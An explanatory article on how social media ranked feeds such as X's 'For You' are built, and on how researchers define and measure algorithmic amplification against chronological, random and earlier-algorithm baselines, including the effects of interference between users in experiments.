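# Algorithmic amplification: how ranked feeds change what people see, and how the change is measured

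## How a ranked feed is built

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X (Twitter until 2023) show most of their content in a feed, a column of posts that the user scrolls from the top. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. A ranked feed, such as X's "For you" tab, shows posts that the platform's algorithm has selected and ordered, usually by how likely the user is to respond to them.

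The order of posts in a feed matters because few people reach the end, so the rule that sets the order also determines, in practice, which posts people see. Instagram has reported that by 2016, before it began ranking, its users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses this figure to show why platforms rank posts.

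Algorithmic amplification is the difference between the exposure that content gets under a ranking system and the exposure it would get under a stated alternative, called the baseline. The central question in studying it is therefore what the user would have seen if the ranking system had been absent or different. That hypothetical feed is called the counterfactual feed. Without this comparison, a view count doesn't show whether ranking helped or hurt a post, because a post with a million views in a ranked feed might have had two million in a chronological one, or ten thousand. No counterfactual feed is neutral. Even newest-first is a simple algorithm, and Narayanan points out that it also gives more reach to accounts that already have a lot.

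### From newest first to ranked

In the 2000s neither Facebook nor Twitter had a button for resharing a post, so a post reached only its author's subscribers. Resharing later let followers pass posts on to their own followers. Twitter worked almost purely this way until 2016, and people usually mean this kind of feed when they say "chronological feed".

Facebook was already ranking its feed in 2010 with a formula called EdgeRank. The formula combined a score for how close the user was to the poster with a weight for the type of item (photos counted more than text, for example), and lowered the result as the item aged. Engineers set these values by hand. The resulting feed was roughly chronological, with older posts from close contacts moved up.

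Twitter made a modest change to its feed in February 2016. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Twitter’s New Algorithmic Filtering Is Here and Optional*, described a setting that placed the "best" tweets at the top when a user opened the app; refreshing the page brought back the normal feed. These tweets came only from accounts the user already followed (SiliconANGLE, 2016). According to Saudi Gazette's *What you need to know about Twitter’s algorithmic timeline*, the block at the top averaged about a dozen tweets, and Twitter planned to turn the setting on by default within weeks but let users turn it off.

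By 2023 ranked feeds were no longer restricted to accounts the user followed. Twitter published a description of its system that year, which said that posts in the average "For You" timeline came half from accounts the user followed and half from accounts they didn't. Facebook and Instagram were also showing more posts from unfollowed accounts, under pressure from TikTok, whose main feed hardly depends on whom a user follows. Twitter, now called X, has since replaced most of its 2023 system with a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, adapted from the Grok model of its sister company xAI. Social Media Today reported that Elon Musk, X's owner, has said ranking there has been "purely AI" since November 2025.

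### From candidate posts to a finished feed

Platforms build a feed in stages because scoring every post for every user would take far too long. *TwERC* (2023), a paper by Twitter researchers on recommending advertisements, describes the usual compromise between computation and quality. A first stage, called candidate generation, uses little computation to narrow the pool, and a second stage uses much more to rank what is left. For each request, Twitter narrowed hundreds of millions of tweets to about 1,500 candidates. A single run still took 220 seconds of processor time, which Twitter split across processors so that the user waited less than a second and a half. The system ran about five billion times a day.

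The candidates come from accounts the user follows and accounts the user doesn't. For followed accounts, Twitter relied in 2023 on a model that estimated how likely any two users were to interact, and it included more tweets from authors with higher estimates. Choosing posts from unfollowed accounts is harder because the user has shown no interest in the author. One method finds posts that people the user follows, or people with similar tastes, have recently engaged with. Engagement means recorded actions such as likes, replies, reposts and viewing time. The more productive method represents each user and each post as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the closeness between them as a measure of relevance. According to the notes that X (2026) published with its code, its current system uses one network to produce embeddings for users and another for posts, then retrieves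 the posts whose embeddings best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to take each of various actions in response to each remaining candidate. X lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, pausing on the post ("dwell"), following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. The model learns these probabilities from past behaviour, mostly from how similar users responded to similar posts. Users count as similar if they engaged with many of the same things. Content and demographic details help mainly when a post or user is new. The individual predictions are not very good. Narayanan notes that users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok.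 But across millions of users, the predictions are accurate enough to determine which posts find an audience.

The system then turns the probabilities into one number per post, by multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results:

Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

A hypothetical platform counts only two actions, giving a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Post A is a pleasant photograph, and Post B is a provocative opinion.

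| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 4% | 3% | 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 | 0.34 |

Post B ranks first, although the user is far more likely to like post A. The weight on replies puts the post that draws arguments on top, even if nobody at the platform wanted to promote arguments. With a reply weight of 3, the two posts would tie at 0.13, and with a lower weight, post A would rank first. Negative actions count in the same way, but with negative weights. If the platform also gave "not interested" a weight of −20, and the model predicted a 1% chance of that response to post B and none to post A, post B's score would fall to 0.14 and it would rank below post A.

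Real weights are no less uneven. In 2018 Facebook adopted a formula of this type, called "meaningful social interactions", with the stated goal of showing more from friends and family and less from media and brands. It gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. In 2019 the company found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Comments kept a high weight, which Narayanan thinks probably favoured divisive posts again, though he says nobody outside the company can be sure without more internal documents. According to Mick's reading of X's published code, in the early December 2026 thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a like counts 0.708, a reply between two users who follow each other counts 20, and "not interested" counts −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. So "purely AI" describes only X's predictions,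 while the company still sets the weights and changes them often.

Which actions the formula counts matters as much. YouTube optimized for clicks until 2012, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, and then switched to expected viewing time. Twitter's 2023 formula apparently didn't count dwelling, or stopping to look at a post. Narayanan welcomed the omission in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023), arguing that people stop to look at trashy posts they would never share. X now counts dwelling. In October 2026 Musk said the company was developing models to better predict how long people watch and whether they finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

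A post's exposure does not rise in proportion to its score. Post B's score in the example is 70% higher than post A's, but this only puts it one place higher in one user's feed. Twitter's code showed that tweets from paying subscribers had their scores multiplied by two to four. Narayanan warns against inferring that their reach, the number of different users who encounter a post, was multiplied by the same amount. The gain could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet.

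The last steps are filtering and mixing. X's model scores each candidate post independently, so one prolific author could take five of the top ten places. A separate step lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly, and another adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The system then sorts the posts, keeps the highest-scoring ones, checks them again for spam, violence and deleted material, and inserts advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

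### Added posts and reordered posts

Ranking adds posts from outside the user's network to the feed and reorders the posts from inside the network. People who argue about amplification often don't distinguish between these two changes.

Suppose the accounts a user follows have published 200 posts since the user's last visit, and the user reads 40 before closing the app. A chronological feed would show the newest 40. A ranked feed limited to followed accounts, like Twitter's 2016 block, might show a different 40 of the same 200, all of which the user could have reached by scrolling further through the chronological feed. If the platform instead fills half the places with posts from unfollowed accounts, the user sees 20 posts that would not have appeared in the chronological feed unless a followed account had reposted them, and 20 fewer posts from followed accounts.

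The two effects can work in opposite directions for the same author. A newspaper may gain readers among people who do not follow it while its own followers see less of it, and a single total would not show either change. Limiting the feed to followed accounts would satisfy users who object to strangers' posts, even if the feed were still ranked. Users who keep missing a friend's news have a different complaint, about the order of posts or about other posts crowding out the friend's.

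Platforms adjust both. In July 2026, X began to make posts between "mutuals", users who follow each other, more visible. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said the algorithm had lacked this information, so friends appeared less often in a user's replies and the reply section felt "more like a battleground" (Ammon News, *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground*, 2026). Two measurements of X's ranked feed taken a few months apart may therefore cover different mixtures of friends and strangers.

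### How responses shape the next feed

A user's actions affect later rankings in two ways. The quicker is through the user's own history of likes, replies and pauses, which is an input to the next prediction, so an evening spent on football videos can change the next morning's feed. The slower is through training. Twitter trained its 2023 ranking network continuously on interactions with tweets, so one user's replies altered the predictions for similar users.

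Platforms prefer signals that require no effort from users because there are many more of them. YouTube researchers wrote in 2016 that for this reason they trained on completed views instead of thumbs-up ratings and surveys. However, Narayanan argues that such signals reflect impulse better than judgement. A user may linger on an angry video and regret it later, but the system records only the time spent.

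The records are also a biased sample of what people like. People pay more attention to posts near the top, so a like for the first post is weaker evidence of preference than a like for the tenth, and engineers have to correct for this. Posts that the system never showed get no response. Small differences can then compound. Narayanan suggests that if one of two posts by the same author is 10% more engaging, it might end up with a hundred times the reach. Authors adapt to these results, and he cites research in which American politicians became less civil on Twitter as incivility brought them more attention. This mutual influence between users and ranking is also one of the main obstacles to measuring amplification.

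### Ranking, removal and sharing

Ranking changes how many people come across a post but leaves it on the platform, whereas removal takes it down for everyone. When a platform deliberately ranks a post lower because it judges the content doubtful, this is called demotion. Users who suspect it has happened to them call it "shadowbanning". They often can't tell, because the post is still up, their followers can still find it, and low reach is common anyway.

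Demotion can nevertheless have nearly the same effect as removal. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network of users who each reshare what they see with some fixed probability. Lowering users' chance of noticing the post by 10% left its reach almost unchanged, but lowering it by 20% cut the reach tenfold, and the post did not spread beyond the part of the network closest to its author. The exact figures are specific to the simulated network, but the abrupt drop is a general property of things that spread from person to person, because each lost viewer is also a lost chance of further sharing.

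Posts can spread through users' sharing without any ranking. Before 2016, a repost on Twitter simply placed the tweet in the feeds of the reposter's followers, and posts still went viral. Few tweets spread widely; in one large dataset, fewer than 1 in 100,000 reached a thousand retweets. In a ranked feed, sharing and ranking reinforce each other. A high predicted chance of a repost raises a post's score, the higher position brings it more viewers, and some of those viewers repost it. Without ranking, a post would lose this boost but users could still repost it, so part of a viral post's audience would have seen it in a chronological feed too.

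## What amplification means and how it is calculated

How much an algorithm amplified a post depends on the baseline, which is the feed that the ranked feed is compared with, so a claim of amplification is incomplete unless it names one. Suppose a post reaches 30,000 people in a ranked feed. It would have reached 20,000 in a chronological feed, 1,000 in a feed of posts drawn at random from the whole platform, and 40,000 under the formula the platform used a year earlier. It is equally correct to say that ranking raised the post's reach by half compared with the chronological feed, multiplied it by 30 compared with the random feed, and cut it by a quarter compared with the old formula.

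People also use "amplification" without comparing anything. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, found that some writers mean a post reached more people than it would have under another design, while others mean only that the platform showed it, or that users saw it without asking for it. In *Making Amplification Measurable* (2023), the same researchers defined "relative algorithmic amplification" as a comparison with a baseline, with user behaviour held constant. Their wording has not become standard, and Wisniak and Belli (2024), in *Measuring and Understanding Amplification on Social Media Platforms*, wrote that there was still no agreed definition.

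A party's posts may get many views because the ranking favours the party or because users engage more with its posts. The condition that behaviour stays constant is meant to separate these two causes, since platforms and regulators can change only the ranking. But people adapt to a new ranking, so their behaviour rarely stays constant for long. When Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers turned to sensational posts about crime. In some experiments users took three to six months to adjust. Stray and colleagues therefore want every amplification figure to come with a time horizon, since the effect in the first week may differ from the effect a year later.

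### Choosing a baseline

Most studies measure amplification against a chronological feed, which favours accounts that post often. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models this feed by giving each followed account attention in proportion to how much it posts. If a user follows only a newspaper that posts 49 times a day and a friend who posts once, the newspaper gets 98% of the user's attention. A ranking system that moves the friend's post to the top then counts as amplifying the friend, although the user might say it had only corrected an imbalance.

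Chronological feeds also have no defence against spam. Stray and colleagues note that they can contain more "borderline" content, which nearly breaks a platform's rules, than more sophisticated rankings. On some platforms it isn't clear what the chronological feed would be. Facebook would have to decide whether to include posts from groups the user has joined, or posts that friends have commented on. On YouTube or Spotify, a newest-first list of everything would be useless.

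A random baseline can draw on posts from the accounts a user follows or from the whole platform. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* uses only followed accounts. Suppose the accounts a participant follows published 1,000 tweets and 100 of them (10%) appeared on the participant's screen. If one group of these accounts published 200 of the tweets and 30 of those (15%) appeared, the group's amplification is +50%, because 15% is one and a half times 10%. Like a chronological feed, this baseline gives more exposure to accounts that publish more.

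A random sample of a platform's content includes material the user would never choose. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) tested several recommenders on works that carry content warnings and compared the recommendations with each user's history. Recommending the most popular works amplified sensitive content most in one dataset, and random selection did in another. A personalized system amplified it least in both, so a baseline of popular or randomly chosen works can itself amplify sensitive content.

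An earlier algorithm is a useful baseline because the platform has actually run it. Engineers can use it to measure the effect of their latest change, but the comparison misses any bias that the old and new versions share. If Facebook had cut the weight of a reshare from 30 likes to 28, comparing the two formulas would have shown almost no amplification of viral posts, even though both heavily favoured them.

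Another candidate comes from European law. According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), an explainer on online advertising, very large platforms must offer a version of their recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. Without personal data, the platform still has to order the posts somehow. If it sorts by overall popularity, someone with unusual interests or a minority language sees mostly what the majority likes. A chronological feed isn't strictly free of personal data, because it uses the list of accounts that the user follows.

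Some researchers compare an account's feed with what the same account saw earlier. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) ran automated accounts with set interests, such as gaming or food, and used as its baseline the share of matching videos that each account saw before personalization set in. This isolates what TikTok learned from the account's behaviour, because any preference that TikTok applies to all new users is already part of the baseline.

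### Reach, ratio and lift

Once there is a baseline, the calculation itself is short. Exposure can mean reach, which for a set of posts counts the users who encounter at least one of them, or it can mean the share of a feed that the posts occupy. Either can go into two formulas:

Amplification ratio = (exposure under ranking ÷ exposure under the baseline − 1) × 100%

Lift = exposure under ranking − exposure under the baseline

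Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) introduced the ratio in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* and applied it to reach. They compared users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed with a sample four times as large on the ranked feed. Because the groups differ in size, reach has to be compared as a proportion of each group. If 60,000 of 400,000 users on ranked feeds encountered a party's tweets on a given day (15%), and 10,000 of 100,000 users on chronological feeds did (10%), the amplification ratio is +50% and the lift is 5 percentage points. A ratio of 0% means equal reach, +100% means double the reach, and a negative ratio means that ranking reduced the party's reach.

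In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead compared the percentage of posts that were, for example, political in X's "For You" and "Following" feeds. They note that the result combines the effects of reordering posts and adding posts from unfollowed accounts.

Measured amplification can depend on whether it is calculated from reach or share. If ranking keeps people scrolling for longer, it can raise the reach of nearly every author. But the shares of a feed always add up to 100%, so one category's share can rise only if another's falls.

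The choice between ratio and lift can reverse the order in which harms appear. The figures below are invented.

| Category | Share of baseline feed | Share of ranked feed | Amplification ratio | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 2% | 3% | +50% | 1 point |
| Political insults | 40% | 46% | +15% | 6 points |

The ratio is much higher for threats than for insults, but the lift is larger for insults. Someone who reads 100 posts a day sees one more threat and six more insults because of ranking. The ratio is better for measuring whether ranking treats kinds of content differently, while the lift better shows how much extra material people receive. Neither is enough to determine which increase is worse, because that also depends on how much damage one threat does compared with one insult.

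Ratios also tend to put rare categories at the top of any list. A category that fills 40% of the baseline feed can rise by at most 150%, because it would then fill the whole ranked feed, while a category at 2% could rise by 4,900%. When the baseline is close to zero, a few posts can change the ratio a lot. Morosini and colleagues switched to lift for their day-by-day comparisons because their accounts often saw no toxic posts in a day's chronological browsing, so calculating a ratio would have meant dividing by zero.

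Some studies use a third scale for qualities that come in degrees, such as how angry a tweet sounds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports the gap between a ranked and a chronological feed in standard deviations, a unit based on how much tweets usually differ from one another. These figures can't be converted into ratios or lifts without more data.

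### Individual and group amplification

Reach counts each person once, no matter how many posts they see, so the amplification of a group differs from the average amplification of its members.

Two parties have two politicians each. Every politician reaches 10 users in the chronological feed and 20 in the ranked feed, an individual amplification of +100%. The parties differ only in how much their politicians' audiences overlap.

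| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Group amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | Both politicians reach the same 10 users (combined reach 10) | Each reaches a different 20 users (combined reach 40) | +300% |
| Party B | Each reaches a different 10 users (combined reach 20) | Both reach the same 20 users (combined reach 20) | 0% |

Party A gains 30 people who had previously seen neither of its politicians. Party B's 20 users now see both of its politicians instead of one, but its reach stays the same because reach counts each person once. If the researchers had counted views instead of people, each party would have gone from 20 to 40, an amplification of +100%.

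A group's amplification can differ from that of its individual members because the combined reach of two sets of posts is at most the sum of their separate reaches, and equals it only when no user sees posts from both. In Twitter's data for 2020, Huszár and colleagues found that parties differed in group amplification, although a politician's party did not predict individual amplification. These results are compatible because the group figure describes how much of the public a party reaches, while the individual figures describe how ranking treats its members. One politician with an enormous audience can also determine the group figure for a party of hundreds. To limit this effect, the researchers repeatedly recalculated the figure with randomly resampled party members.

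Measured amplification also depends on the period over which reach is counted. Huszár and colleagues calculated reach separately for each day. Over a whole month, many users of a chronological feed would see a post from a large party at least once, so the gap between the feeds could shrink even if ranking had the same effect every day.

### From the screen to the reader's attention

A platform can count a post as seen when the app loads it, when it appears on screen, or when it has stayed there for some minimum time. Huszár and colleagues counted a tweet as seen when at least half of its area had been visible for half a second. This rule excludes most tweets that a user scrolls past quickly, though half a second is hardly enough time to read one. Twitter had built the rule into its apps, so the researchers could not test a different one.

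Morosini and colleagues counted every post that the page displayed and their software recorded, with no minimum viewing time. A language model controlled their accounts and processed each post before selecting an action, so the time spent on a post reflected the model's speed rather than any interest. Their figures for X and the earlier ones for Twitter are therefore based on counts of different events, although both are presented as amplification ratios.

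Stray and colleagues recommend measuring impressions, the number of times people see the content, because users decide what to like or share but have little control over which posts appear. A measure based on likes would mix the platform's choices with the users' choices. However, engagement is easier to observe from outside the platform than impressions are.

A post's position on screen greatly affects how much attention it gets. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of a popular Reddit feed with ten posts each, and asked them to pick up to three posts to read more about. Different participants saw the same ten posts in rotated order. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place lowered the odds that participants would pick it by about 40%, although few of them mentioned position as a reason. The move did not change how relevant,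 trustworthy or well made they thought the post was.

*Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a live feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, also found that likes and reposts depended strongly on a post's position in the feed. The Reddit experiment is better evidence that position itself was the cause, because a live feed may put better posts higher.

One way to include position is to give each appearance a weight that falls with rank. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) does this with a standard formula from research on search engines:

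Weight = 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1)

Exposure can be weighted by a post's position in the feed, so that the top post has a weight of 1, the third 0.5 and the fifteenth 0.25. A study of posts with identical text in Bluesky feeds found that the better-ranked copy received 66% of the exposure on average. If 1,000 people see a post in fifteenth place in a chronological feed and 1,000 see it in first place in a ranked one, its amplification is 0% when only reach is counted and +300% when the weights are applied.

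The formula's drop in attention is an assumption and may be too steep or too shallow for a given app. It gives posts in sixth to tenth place about two-thirds less attention than the top post, a larger drop than Chan and colleagues measured. But their participants had up to two minutes for ten posts and had to choose at least one, so they probably looked further down than people scrolling on a phone.

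### Errors in labelling

To measure whether ranking amplifies toxic or political posts, researchers have to decide which posts are toxic or political. With hundreds of thousands of posts, they usually use a classifier, a program that assigns labels automatically. The classifier's mistakes affect the ratio and the lift differently.

In the earlier invented example of threats and insults, a classifier might find 80% of the posts in each category but also wrongly flag 5% of all other posts. The baseline share of threats would then appear to be 6.5% (0.8 × 2% + 0.05 × 98%) instead of 2%, because most of the flagged posts would be false alarms. The ranked share would appear to be 7.25%.

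| Category | True ratio | Measured ratio | True lift | Measured lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | +50% | +12% | 1 point | 0.75 points |
| Political insults | +15% | +13% | 6 points | 4.5 points |

The classifier's errors shrink both lifts by a quarter, so their order stays the same. But the errors nearly eliminate the high ratio for threats, leaving the ratio for insults slightly higher. These results assume that the classifier has the same error rates in both feeds. If it misreads slang or jokes more often in posts from unfollowed accounts, its errors could also produce apparent amplification where there is none.

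Morosini and colleagues found an existing program adequate for labelling toxicity, but existing programs performed poorly on political and polarizing posts from the weeks after the 2024 American election. They instead wrote detailed instructions for a language model and checked its labels against 200 posts they labelled by hand. A check of this size can reveal large errors in a common category. But if a category makes up 2% of posts, a random sample of 200 would contain about four examples, too few to estimate how many the model misses.

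Sometimes there is no correct label to check against. Huszár and colleagues sorted American news outlets by political leaning, using ratings from two organizations, AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. The pattern of amplification they found depended on which ratings they used. The two organizations mostly agreed about outlets on the right, but Ad Fontes tended to place outlets on the left closer to neutral than AllSides did. The researchers published both sets of results and declined to say which ratings were better.

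### Proposals for standard measures

Several groups have proposed measures that platforms or outsiders could publish regularly. Most of these measures use a simpler comparison in place of a counterfactual feed.

Belli and Wisniak (2023), in *What's in an Algorithm?*, propose that platforms publish a label modelled on food nutrition labels. It would list the accounts with the most and the fewest "normalized impressions", which are views divided by the author's follower count and number of posts. An account with 10,000 followers that gets 100,000 views from 20 posts would score 0.5, and one with 1,000 followers that gets 10,000 views from 5 posts would score 2. They concede that views may not grow in proportion to followers and posts, in which case the score would favour accounts of certain sizes.

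They would also publish the ratio of views by followers to views by everyone else. If two accounts have equal scores, but one gets 90% of its views from people who don't follow it and the other gets 50%, they consider the first more amplified. Followers are expected to see an account's posts, but the platform chose to show them to strangers. The ratio works less well for reposts, which reach strangers through other users' choices. It also misses ranking within followers' feeds, so a politician whose posts always appear at the top of those feeds would hardly look amplified. For privacy and practical reasons, the labels would cover only elected officials and other prominent accounts. Wisniak and Belli later described the labels as dashboards that would update almost instantly.

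For misinformation, the baseline is often the author's usual engagement. In *Misinformation Amplification Analysis and Tracking Dashboard*, written for the Integrity Institute, Allen divided the engagement on a false post by the average engagement on its author's posts over the previous two weeks. Around the American midterm elections of 2022, this ratio averaged 35 on Twitter, 29 on TikTok, 6.1 on YouTube, 4.2 on Facebook and 2.9 on Instagram. The sample consisted of posts that fact-checkers had examined, and fact-checkers are more likely to notice posts that spread widely. Engagement meant views on TikTok and YouTube but likes, replies and retweets on Twitter.

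Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 1* (2025) compares accounts with one another. Its "misinformation premium" is the engagement per post per 1,000 followers for accounts that repeatedly share misinformation, divided by the same figure for credible accounts. The premium was about 8 on YouTube, 7 on Facebook, 5 on Instagram and X, and 2 on TikTok. LinkedIn had no premium.

TikTok ranks second on Allen's list but last among the platforms with a premium on Science Feedback's. The years and samples differ, but the choice of baseline may also explain part of the gap. Any creator's video on TikTok can reach far more people than usual, so posts can greatly exceed their author's average without unreliable accounts having much advantage over reliable ones. Neither measure isolates the effect of ranking. For example, a false story that users repost eagerly would also exceed its author's average in a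 chronological feed.

### A system without a neutral state

Lum and Lazovich (2023), in *The Myth of "The Algorithm"*, object to the basic comparison between a ranked feed and a neutral one. Besides the algorithm that ranks the main feed, a platform has others that suggest accounts to follow, order search results and score posts for toxicity, and staff add rules by hand. All of these influence whom people follow, and a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts they follow. If a platform has spent years recommending certain accounts, they have gained followers as a result and also do well in its chronological feed. Subtracting that feed as a baseline therefore leaves the effect of those past recommendations out of the measured amplification.

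A simulation by Lum and Lazovich shows that past boosts can distort measurements of amplification. In each round, 100 accounts with identical tastes each post a random number. Ranking shows users the posts closest to their own, but gives a few accounts an undeserved boost. Users have a 5% chance of following each account they are shown. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich compared how often the favoured accounts appeared in ranked and chronological feeds. When the boost had been the same throughout, they measured no amplification, however large the boost was. When there had been no boost in the past, the same method correctly showed that a large boost gave the favoured accounts about four times as much exposure. When a strong boost in the past had been replaced by a weak one, the favoured accounts appeared to be at a disadvantage.

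The simulation's users pick at random among the accounts they see, which is a deliberate simplification. Real people follow accounts that interest them, so the size of the error on a real platform is unknown. The mechanism is realistic, however. Huszár and colleagues say that Twitter's chronological group still received follow suggestions, personalized search results and trending topics, and that these users shouldn't be described as free of algorithmic recommendations. Past exposure is also correlated with present exposure in the Bluesky data. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* found that authors whose posts a feed had not shown before got less exposure than others for identical text, though this doesn't establish that the earlier exposure was the cause.

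A chronological baseline can therefore show what today's users, with their current follow lists, would see if the platform stopped ranking their feeds, but not how much the platform as a whole has favoured an author over the years. Lum and Lazovich would drop the baseline and measure the underlying concerns directly. For harmful content, they would count how many people see it, which they call "algorithmic exposure". For unfairness, they would measure how unevenly views are spread among authors and groups, which they call "algorithmic inequality". They would also measure readers' satisfaction, so that a platform couldn't even out the views by showing people posts they don't want.

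These counts are easier to define, but they don't show what caused the exposure. A harmful post could reach a large audience because of ranking, reposts or the author's existing followers, and changing the ranking would help only in the first case. Stray and colleagues also reject the idea of a neutral baseline, but they still compare algorithms, and they recommend testing more than two. If a type of content gets more exposure under one ranking than under several different alternatives, the finding depends less on the choice of any one alternative.

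## Why the feed without ranking cannot be observed directly

A platform can switch off ranking for one user and record what that user sees. But everyone else still has a ranked feed, and their reposts and posting habits affect what reaches this user. The record therefore shows only what one user sees when the platform stops ranking that user's feed alone. Nobody can observe what everyone would see if the platform had never ranked posts, because the platform's actual history includes ranking.

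Someone deciding whether to use X's "Following" tab needs only the narrow answer, because one person's choice leaves the rest of X unchanged. A government deciding whether to restrict ranking across a country needs something closer to the broad answer. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a move by Australia's government to make chronological feeds the default. This could help other countries judge such a policy. But even a nationwide change would start from follow lists and habits that formed under ranking, and Australians would still read authors abroad who write for ranked feeds.

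Researchers who test recommendation systems want to know the difference between giving a new system to all users and giving it to none. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) defines this difference as the global treatment effect. An ordinary experiment observes neither half of it, as Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. A patient in a drug trial at least reveals one of the two outcomes of interest, with the drug or without it. A user's feed also depends on what the platform does with other people's feeds:

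Wanted: (user ranked, everyone else ranked) − (user chronological, everyone else chronological)

Observed: (user ranked, everyone else mixed) − (user chronological, everyone else mixed)

### Interference between users

Interference means that one user's assignment in an experiment affects what other users see or do. On social media, this can happen through reposts. Suppose a post would reach 10% of users if no feeds were ranked. In an experiment, it reaches 20% of the users with ranked feeds. Some of them repost it, and their reposts appear in their followers' chronological feeds, which raises the post's reach in the chronological group to 14%.

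| | Reach with ranking | Reach without ranking | Amplification ratio | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the experiment reports | 20% | 14% | +43% | 6 points |
| Everyone ranked against no one ranked | 20% | 10% | +100% | 10 points |

The example assumes that ranked users would see the post 20% of the time if the chronological group did not exist. This is reasonable when the group is small, as Twitter's holdback group was, because its members then have little effect on what others see. But almost everyone they follow has a ranked feed, so the chronological group's figure is badly distorted. No split between the groups gets both figures right. An even split, for example, would bring the 14% closer to 10% but would also pull the ranked figure below 20%, because half of the people who might repost the post would be less likely to see it.

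Two ranking algorithms can also affect each other by learning from the same data. Brennan and colleagues call the resulting error "symbiosis bias". They analysed a test on a recommender system with millions of users, in which one version of the algorithm boosted recently published content. The company assigned whole countries to one version or the other, so that friends would mostly be in the same group. Among the control countries, engagement with the boosted content was still higher where users had previously consumed much the same content as users in the boosted countries. The control algorithm had apparently learned from the extra engagement elsewhere. A chronological feed doesn't learn from engagement, so this problem matters most when the baseline is another algorithm, such as an earlier version.

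Brennan and colleagues simulated three remedies, each of which reduced the bias but had a drawback. Researchers can assign clusters of similar users together, but this works only to the extent that people who influence one another are in the same cluster. They can train each algorithm only on its own users' data, but both algorithms then perform worse, and the decline may be larger for the one with fewer users. Or they can divide the posts as well as the users, which leaves each algorithm with fewer posts to recommend. Another design switches the whole platform back and forth between two systems, but effects carry over from one period to the next. For example, someone who follows an account during a ranked week still follows it in the chronological week.

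Statistical corrections require data on who influences whom. *A/B testing under Interference with Partial Network Information* (2024) presents a method that needs only a list that includes everyone who might influence a given user, such as all the people in the same area. On a platform that recommends strangers' posts from anywhere, that list could contain most of the other users.

### When the error runs the other way

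Interference shrinks the measured effect when it moves a post's reach in the chronological group in the same direction as ranking does in the ranked group. This also happens with posts that ranking suppresses. If a post would reach 10% of users without ranking, but reaches only 5% of the ranked group and is reposted less there, its reach in the chronological group might fall to 7%. The measured effect would then be −29% instead of −50%.

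The experiment instead overstates amplification when ranking raises a post's reach among ranked users but lowers it among chronological users. Ranked feeds might show a post to more people but fill the rest of the screen with strangers' videos, so that users repost less of what their friends write. Chronological users depend on those reposts, so the post could reach 20% of ranked users but only 8% of chronological users. The experiment would then show +150%, although the true figure is still +100%.

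Experiments that boost authors or posts, instead of changing users' feeds, can overstate an effect because the boosted posts compete with posts that got no boost. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) discuss this case in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*. If a platform boosts 1% of new posts, those posts overtake the other 99%. If it gives all new posts the same boost, they can no longer overtake one another, so each gains much less than in the test. Engineers try to correct for this by working out where the boosted posts would have ranked if every new post had received the boost.

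Li and colleagues also prove that shared data can make the worse of two algorithms look better. An algorithm that always shows the item with the best record so far can settle on a mediocre item early and never learn that another is better, so on its own its losses grow steadily with time. If it shares data with an algorithm that sometimes tries uncertain items, it gets the results of those trials without the losses from the failed ones, and its total losses stay below a fixed limit. It then outperforms the other algorithm in the experiment, although it would do far worse if the company used it for everyone.

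The experiment picks the right winner if the worse algorithm is worse because it tries too many uncertain items. To tell the two situations apart, Li and colleagues suggest moving more users to the apparent winner in steps. If overall performance falls as its share of users grows, the experiment has probably picked the wrong one. Their proofs concern performance, such as clicks, but a study that measures amplification against an older algorithm also compares two systems that share data.

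### Follow lists and habits formed under ranking

Past recommendations can also distort a chronological baseline through users' follow lists, as Lum and Lazovich showed in a simulation. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts that all post equally often, and found 30 of them through the ranked feed. Politics makes up 40% of the posts from those 30 accounts and 10% of the posts from the other 70. The user's chronological feed would be 19% political. If the ranked feed is 25% political, the measured lift is 6 points. If the user had never had a ranked feed and followed only the other 70 accounts, the chronological feed would be 10% political and the lift would be 15 points.

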